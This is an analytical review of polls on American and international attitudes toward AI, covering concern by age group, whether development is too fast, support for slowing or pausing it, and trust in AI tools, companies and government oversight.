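The steady national figure since 2023 is the result of opposite movements in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
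| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Even with 400 respondents per age group, the margin of error on a change would be 7 or 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. The oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by 2026. Excitement among under-30s fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

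AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported a very different age pattern in a June 2026 poll, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Its opt-in sample may include young people who are unusually fond of technology. The institute also asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about "the risks", which may have made older respondents think of different things. A single poll does not contradict the rise among young adults, which also appears in two other series.

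### Polls with a different pattern

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Americans' views of AI thus seem to have improved for two years and then worsened, while their feelings about AI in daily life stayed much the same. The two questions differ enough that both results can be right. Someone can decide that AI has done less damage to society than they expected and still feel uneasy about where it is going.

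In Gallup's 2026 survey, 9% of respondents thought AI did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. The share of adults under 30 who thought it did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among the public as a whole, that share has only returned to its 2023 level.

Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option. The first two results below come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and Quinnipiac University published the third.

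| Poll | More harm | More good | No opinion | More harm, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |

The 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 came partly from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell by 7 points. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting harm rose by about 8 points. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

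The share of Americans expecting harm from AI in daily life did not rise between March and September 2026, despite the OpenAI incidents and Coxon's resignation. Few survey questions were worded the same before and after these events, so this result is useful evidence that they did not make Americans gloomier about AI in general. People may still have taken the warnings seriously, since someone can become more afraid of what AI might do in ten years without changing their view of how it will affect their daily life now.

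The most frequent measurements come from an automated daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Since April 2024, the survey has recruited 11 Americans a day through Prolific and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Answers range from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement).

Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the 30 days to the end of May 2026. It rose slowly from 2024, by about 0.4 points a year, until around April 2025, then fell by about 1 point a year. Jones puts the turning point at 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days.

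The published margins of error for the 30-day averages, about 0.05 points, look too small. Each average covers only about 330 people, and their answers vary enough that the margin should be nearer 0.18. The fall of 0.53 is still too large to be due to chance. As with the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, which also used Prolific, the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single average.

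Jones found that support fell faster among younger people, in line with the other polls. Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election. People who described themselves as willing to take risks were also much more supportive than people who avoid them. Each additional point of willingness on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with 0.2 points more support for AI.

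Gallup, Quinnipiac and the daily survey all suggest that attitudes toward AI cooled again from about 2025, but the national figures on excitement and concern hardly show it. One reason may be that people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become far more concerned without changing their answer. A seven-point scale can register some of that change.

### Whether development is too fast

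About two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for *The Economist* that ended on 1 June. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from the late September AP-NORC poll, which questioned a probability sample of 2,140 adults. In 2023, 49% thought development was too fast in AIMS, a survey of attitudes to AI by the research group Sentience Institute (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*).

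| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The three results from 2026 look almost identical, but the polls differ in how many people were undecided. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, presumably because the interviewers did not offer that answer, and people without a firm view may have chosen "about right" instead. The poll also asked about AI technology in the United States, not AI in general. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the events of summer and early September changed the share who think AI is moving too fast, though the AP-NORC poll shows no sign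 of a large increase.

The rise since 2023 is more convincing because AIMS and Pew had similar shares of undecided respondents. But the pollsters and samples differed, so the 14-point increase is only a rough estimate.

In May, TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported a higher figure, 71%, from another Economist/YouGov poll. That poll may not have offered a "not sure" option, since the four levels of worry about job loss reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* add up to 100%. If it didn't, the 71% is consistent with the 74% among people with an opinion a few weeks later, and Americans did not become more relaxed in between.

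Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said AI was moving too fast in two polls, though the gap between the parties differed. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view around the start of June, while AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. The gap may have grown after Trump opposed a slowdown, but the polls also used different methods. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development, and 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly.

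Older people are more likely to think AI is developing too fast. In the poll with the 71% result, 79% of those aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. In YouGov's later poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Young adults have become about as concerned as older people about AI in daily life but are still less likely to think it is developing too fast, so concern and preferred pace are evidently separate opinions, though they often go together.

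People who say AI is developing "too fast" may mean faster than regulators, schools or safety research can cope with, or just that the speed surprises them. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. None of these answers shows what people want done about the speed of development.

### Slowing down or stopping

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their thinking. Of those asked, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

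More than three-quarters wanted companies to slow down or stop, but only 30% wanted them to stop, and that option would let development resume once someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for slowing down was much lower in some earlier polls. AI Impacts lists a Public First poll from 2023 in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. But in an AI Policy Institute poll cited in the AIMS article, 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. Opinion cannot differ that much between two national samples from the same year, so the questions and answer options must account for much of the gap.

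For *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), Verasight asked respondents in January 2024 whether AI development should speed up to improve lives and the economy or slow down to reduce safety risks. They could also place themselves in the middle. In total, 47% leaned towards slowing down, including 24% who fully favoured it, while 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% took neither side.

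Support for a slowdown has probably grown since then, given that many more people now say AI is moving too fast. Comparing the 77% in September 2026 with Public First's 33% still exaggerates the growth. Public First offered one answer for people who wanted less speed, while Quinnipiac offered two, and the milder one, slowing down, may have attracted people without strong views.

### Questions with only two answers

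Pollsters get especially large majorities for caution when they offer only two choices. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

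Each question paired speed with something unattractive, such as mistakes or weaker safety rules, or made caution sound like common sense, although none of these organisations campaigns for a slowdown. The China question at least gave people a reason to want speed. People content with the present pace had no answer that matched their view and had to choose a side.

The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, advocates caution, as TIME notes. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three approaches to the most advanced AI, two at a time: mandatory safety and security standards, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and no regulation.

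| Pair of options | Mandatory standards | Temporary ban | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | – | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | – | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | – | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters' support for banning more powerful AI depended on the alternative the poll offered, with 63% in favor in one version of the question and 21% in the other. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and an AI company the second. The institute reasonably concludes that the 63% mostly reflects opposition to having no regulation.

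The descriptions also made the standards option more appealing. It included protection against AI that creates biological weapons or evades human control, while the option without regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but none of the options included the advantages of faster AI, such as earlier medical discoveries.

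In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is fairly close to the ban that only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. Some people may see a difference between the two, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Others probably agreed because the statement sounded sensible and they were offered no alternative.

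The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, took a different approach in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Participants read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which matches skilled professionals, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at almost all mental tasks. They then rated possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against developing each kind.

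On superhuman AI, the firm classified 64% of respondents as "not bought in". This group includes the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and, by subtraction, about 34% who would accept it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, so not all of the 64% opposed it outright. Another 16% were content with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible. For expert-level AI, 56% were "not bought in" and 17% were content with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible.

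The descriptions gave most respondents more information than an ordinary poll would. Respondents read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many AI researchers thought expert-level systems could lead to superhuman ones within months or weeks. The poll had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show how much the descriptions changed the answers. It is better evidence of what Americans think after considering the subject than of what they already thought.

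Participants rated several policies separately, so they could support more than one. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least a third must have supported both, although the two policies are incompatible. These participants may have meant that either policy would be better than the present situation.

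### Disliking AI, slowing it and stopping it

Disliking AI, wanting companies to develop it more slowly and wanting them to stop are different opinions, though news stories about a backlash often treat them as one. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll helps to separate them because the same people answered all the relevant questions. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 24% of Americans therefore wanted a slowdown or a stop without expecting more harm than good.

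Only 30% of Americans chose to stop development, so at least 23% expected more harm than good but did not choose to stop it. They may think that slower development would prevent the harm, or that stopping would be impractical or have too many drawbacks.

Milder feelings are common too. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A cautious person may well use AI and want it to improve. In the daily survey, average support for further development was still slightly positive in May 2026, three months after 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

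Many people are torn even about superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette reported that 67% of Americans considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. At least 33% must therefore have accepted both.

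## Trust in AI companies and in government oversight

Trust in AI can mean trust in the output of AI tools, in the companies that build or use them, or in the governments responsible for oversight. A person can rely on a chatbot to explain a tax form but expect its maker to put profit before safety, or admire the company but doubt that Congress understands its products. People who want AI companies to slow down may think the technology itself is dangerous, or they may not trust the people in charge of it.

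Some polls leave the object of trust open. In February 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it little or not at all, but respondents could have had any of these things in mind. Other questions are more specific:

| Object of trust | Poll | What counts as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of AI tools | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 21% |
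| Businesses that use AI | Gallup, 2026 | Trust them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Have "a lot" of or "some" trust in them | 24% |
| Federal government | CBS News (2026), May 2026 | Its policy certainly or probably will make sure AI is used appropriately | 32% |

All four shares are low, but they do not show what people trust least, because the questions measured different levels of trust. Trusting information "most of the time" is a stronger endorsement than having "some" trust in a chief executive.

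### Trust in AI tools

Americans' trust in AI's output hardly changed as they grew more pessimistic about the technology. In April 2025, 22% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), and in March 2026, 21% did. Over those eleven months, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. This growing pessimism therefore probably had little to do with the quality of the answers people were getting.

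In March 2026, 49% said that people could trust the information "only some of the time", the most common answer. That is a sensible view of a tool that makes mistakes, so the 27% who said "hardly ever" are a better measure of distrust.

Most Americans would not rely on AI alone to read medical scans, even if it proved more accurate than a human. When Quinnipiac University asked about this case, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical procedures. Wanting a human who can overrule AI resembles the concern about loss of control, but people can also want this for ordinary reasons, such as having someone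 to complain to if they are rejected for a job.

Rutgers researchers surveyed an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults in July 2026 and compared the results with a survey from late 2024. Overall confidence in AI "to act in the public interest" barely changed, at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If warnings about AI risk had persuaded people in both parties, confidence should have fallen in both. The change in presidents between the two surveys more naturally explains the split, since people may judge AI partly by the politicians who promote it.

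The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over the same period. Since average confidence did not fall, some of the anger may have come from people who had never had much confidence in AI. Half of all adults were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users, so regular use does not seem to remove the worry.

### Trust in AI companies

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. This result doesn't show whether trust has risen or fallen. It also doesn't show how much of the distrust is specific to AI, because the question covered only AI companies and Americans may distrust the heads of large companies in general.

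Some distrust of AI leaders may also rest on little information. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked poll respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Five percent said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they didn't know enough to answer. In September 2026, only about 2% gave no opinion on the leaders. Many people may have formed a view in between, but it is also easy to distrust people you know little about.

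In an August 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, listed by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. This distrust predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, though they may have deepened it.

Gallup and Bentley University have the best trend data, but they ask about businesses that use AI, so a respondent might think of a bank or an insurer rather than OpenAI. The share of respondents who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, although their share fell from 41% to 35%.

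The fall was much larger among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Yet in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 26% of adults born in 1997 or later trusted AI's output most or almost all of the time, if anything slightly more than the 21% of all adults. Young people seem to have lost trust in how businesses will use AI without losing trust in the tools. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs also rose by 13 points in a year, so fear for their careers is at least as plausible a cause of the lost trust as fear of losing control of AI.

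The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll on who should decide how it develops. Technology companies ranked fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

### Why company leaders warn about their own products

Some of the best-known warnings about AI have come from AI company leaders, whom most Americans distrust. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes three versions of the suspicion that these leaders give the warnings for gain. Two versions date back to 2023. One is that the warnings advertise a powerful product, and the other is that they distract people from present harms. The third and most popular is that the companies seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve their own interests, for instance by making compliance too expensive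 for smaller rivals.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that the timing of the companies' warnings looked convenient because both were preparing to sell shares to the public and the midterm elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said existential risk had once again drawn attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

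In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng blames public distrust of AI on warnings about its dangers. He argues that leading companies exaggerate the danger to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons, and that part of the public has believed them. He also warns against using fear to obtain laws that hold back competing products, such as open-source models. Like almost everyone who knows the industry well, Ng has a commercial interest in it, since his company, DeepLearning.AI, sells AI training.

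His claim about the effect on trust is hard to confirm. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses rose for two years after the famous warnings of 2023, though it might have risen faster without them. Gallup also measures a different kind of trust from the one he thinks the companies have damaged.

Alexander defends the leaders by arguing that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or higher. Some people have also lost money by warning about AI. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, by contrast, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

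Alexander also points out that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei talked publicly about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. These statements are very hard to explain as preparation for a share sale in 2026.

This evidence makes it unlikely that Amodei invented his fears, but a sincere person can still speak when it is profitable or prefer rules that suit his own company. Sincerity also does not explain why someone would build a technology he considers so dangerous. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, notes that the leaders call AI potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. They may believe that a more careless rival would otherwise win, though that belief would also be convenient for an ambitious person.

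The companies reject the accusation. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is stronger evidence than an essay because the company gives something up, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

An AI company's warning about AI can be true even if the company would profit from rules that hurt its competitors. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI company leaders may be giving such warnings out of self-interest, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

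Published polls provide little evidence about which of these explanations the public believes. The closest question comes from CBS News, which asked in May 2026 what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI.

| Are companies encouraging AI's use to... | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
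| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

At least 49% of respondents must have thought that companies wanted both power for themselves and scientific progress. Most people evidently have mixed views of the companies. Large majorities of both Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) thought the companies wanted power.

This question is about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Someone who thinks the companies want power could hear a warning as a bid for favourable rules, or as an admission so damaging that it must be true. People also bring up motives without being shown a list. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans open questions about AI, developers' intentions and desire for profit were one of the main themes. In Engagious' focus groups, company heads' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives, which suggests that reactions vary, but no one has measured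 how many people take such warnings as candour and how many as marketing.

### Trust in government oversight

Americans want more AI regulation but do not expect the government to regulate well. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), 67% said that federal policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use. Eighty percent of Democrats held this view, compared with 47% of Republicans, while 52% of Republicans expected the policy to work. Republicans were presumably more confident because their party held the White House.

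Two pollsters found that most people thought the government had done too little. Quinnipiac University found that this share rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) reported 65% in a survey that began in February and 68% in one that ended on 19 July. Before rounding, the rise was 2.5 points, but the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise.

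Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times. Comparing their answers gives a more sensitive test, because differences between two samples cannot distort it. Within this group the share rose by 3.4 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, which is just short of clear evidence for an increase. In July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, the president's own party, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

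Neither party has won much confidence on AI. Labow reports that in late September 2026, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told them she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but did not think the Democrats would do better.

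Proposals that rely on outside experts may be so popular because supporters do not need to trust AI companies, and need to trust politicians only enough to enforce safety standards. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

### Does distrust make people want a slowdown?

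In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The share of Americans who held both views could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 73%. We would need each respondent's answers, rather than national totals, to tell whether the people who distrust AI leaders are also the ones who fear AI.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed trust in governments and companies as parts of the system behind AI, using the AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults in May–July 2023. The respondents came from online panels and matched the population on age, gender, race, education, income and region. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 3.09 for governments and 3.42 for companies, both below the midpoint of 4.

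Bullock and colleagues examined which kinds of trust were associated with support for slowing AI development, and which with support for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They used regression, which estimates how strongly one trait is associated with another among people who are alike on the other traits in the analysis. A coefficient of 0.23 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first trait are, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher on the second. The researchers first ran the analysis without respondents' perception of risk, then with it.

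| Trait | Slowing, without risk | Slowing, with risk | Ban, without risk | Ban, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. People who rated the risk 1.6 points higher on the seven-point scale scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about a point higher on support for a ban. People who trusted companies or AI technology were less supportive of slowing development. The +0.05 for trust in companies is small enough to be due to chance.

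By contrast, among people with equal trust in companies and in AI technology, those who trusted governments more were slightly more in favour of slowing AI down (a coefficient of +0.09). Before the researchers adjusted for those other kinds of trust, trust in governments went with less support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), because people who trusted governments usually trusted companies as well (a correlation of 0.68).

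The larger coefficients for government in the table come from an index that also included a question about whether governments had the power to regulate AI effectively, so much of the index probably reflects a belief that regulation can work. If so, doubts about the government's competence may reduce support for a slowdown, even among people who are afraid of AI.

The link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI fell by about half, from −0.27 to −0.14, once the analysis included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. But at least two sequences of events would produce this result:

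- Distrust of companies → belief that AI is risky → support for a slowdown
- Belief that AI is risky → distrust of companies, and also support for a slowdown

Whether distrust or the perception of risk came first, distrustful people would be more likely to want a slowdown, and that link would be weaker among people who saw the same amount of risk. Researchers can't tell which opinion came first from a survey that asks every question once, at the same time.

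A general suspicion of powerful institutions could also explain all three opinions. Bullock and colleagues controlled for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI, but not for this suspicion, and they acknowledge that they could not test causation.

The analysis is also weak evidence about alignment in particular. The risk score averaged agreement with four statements, and only one was about extinction. The other three were about harm to the respondent, people in the United States and future generations, and that harm could include lost jobs or invasions of privacy. The extinction statement had the lowest average agreement of the four, at 3.86 out of 7, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations.

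Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help to show whether fear of AI or loss of trust in AI companies came first. If people who became more afraid in one survey had lost trust by the next, but those who lost trust first did not later become more afraid, fear would be more likely to have come first. Annenberg has shown that repeated interviews are practical, as 93% of its spring respondents answered again in the summer. However, neither of its 2026 surveys asked about trust in AI companies or fear of losing control of AI.

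## Differences between countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found large differences between countries in excitement and concern about AI. It compares the answers that 28,333 adults in 24 countries gave to a Pew Research Center question between January and April 2025 with those of Americans surveyed in June. Warnings that AI could escape human control made news far beyond the United States, so the differences suggest that these warnings alone don't explain Americans' unease. The table shows 12 of the 25 countries.

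| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 6% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 1% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
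| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| Median of all 25 | 34% | 42% | 16% | – |

Americans and Italians were the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI and South Koreans the least, but most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited. If that answer also counts as concern, the share is 88% in the United States and 77% in South Korea, and the gap shrinks from 34 points to 11. In India, a quarter of respondents gave no answer, and 26% of those who did answer were mainly concerned. The first column therefore overstates how much calmer South Koreans and Indians are about AI than Americans.

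A country's ranking also depends on the question asked. Japanese respondents seemed fairly relaxed about AI in Pew's survey, but Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 70% of Japanese respondents felt at least moderately worried about AI and only 37% felt excited. Their study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. Japan and Finland had the smallest shares of people willing to trust AI systems, at 25–28%.

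In Pew's 2025 survey, 31% of Swedes were mainly concerned about AI, below the survey's median, and 22% were mainly excited, above it. In March 2026, the Swedish think tank Futurion and the Seismic Foundation asked 2,013 Swedes how AI would affect social problems within five years. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) reports that Swedes were more negative than people in five other countries had been in 2025. They were most pessimistic about false information and unemployment. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

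### Change since late 2022

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again later. These surveys provide the best evidence on whether public opinion moved in the same direction across countries.

| Answer, average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Consider AI systems trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI's output | 52% | 43% |
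| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

Worry about AI rose in 15 of the 17 countries. Concern about particular risks rose in nine and fell in none, so opinion of AI worsened outside the United States too. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44%. South Korea was the main exception. Excitement about AI rose there from 57% to 75%, but fell in 11 other countries.

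Gillespie and colleagues think that people became more cautious because they used AI tools more and noticed the tools' errors. That would explain a loss of trust in AI's output, but the same two years included the pause letter, the extinction statement and many news stories about deepfakes and jobs. Two surveys cannot separate these influences. Both this study and Pew's ended well before the incidents and resignations of 2026.

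### Where pollsters have asked about losing control

Most international surveys ask about AI in general. Gillespie and colleagues listed 13 possible harms, including job loss, hacking, false information and system failure, but not an AI system escaping human control. Pew's question doesn't mention any particular danger.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and asked about loss of control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. They put concern about loss of control at around 60% in "various polls", including this one. The figure is not broken down by country, so it doesn't show whether the French, Germans and Poles fear losing control of AI as much as Americans do.

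Loss of control did not stand out from other fears. According to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. About a third said AI made them hopeful about the future, about a third said it made them fearful, and the rest were somewhere in between.

As in the United States, people were concerned about AI but did not treat it as a priority. Respondents in the five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries a year later, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). AI may have become more important to people in the meantime, but Public First's countries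 also included India, Nigeria and Vietnam, and asking about the next five years makes people more likely to choose a problem they expect to grow.

Ipsos (2026) compared France, India, the Philippines, Brazil and the United States, and described the French as especially concerned about job security, privacy and "control". Concern about control is weak evidence of fear about alignment, since people may be thinking of control over their personal data.

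### China

Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI worldwide. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 68% were willing to trust AI systems, 69% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and more than 80% felt optimistic and excited, while only 43% felt worried. Over 90% had at least moderate confidence that large technology companies would develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 46% in New Zealand.

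Two-thirds of them were at least moderately concerned about the listed harms, the lowest share among the 47 countries. Job loss was at or near the top of their concerns, whereas people in most countries worried more about hacking or the loss of human contact.

These figures from China warrant more caution than those from most other countries. Foreign researchers need official approval to run surveys there and must work through licensed local firms, and Pew's comparison did not include the country. Respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes, which probably affects answers about the government and large companies more than those about hacking. Online panels also tend to miss older, poorer and rural people. The study had no question about losing control of AI, so it cannot show whether Chinese people fear that less than Americans do.

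### Income and growth

People in poorer countries tend to be more trusting of AI and more hopeful about its benefits, but not less concerned about its risks. In the 47-country study, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and more of them expected benefits (90% against 79%). The shares concerned about the risks were almost identical, at 78% and 79%. People in poorer countries may be more trusting and hopeful because they have more to gain from a technology that can stand in for scarce doctors or teachers.

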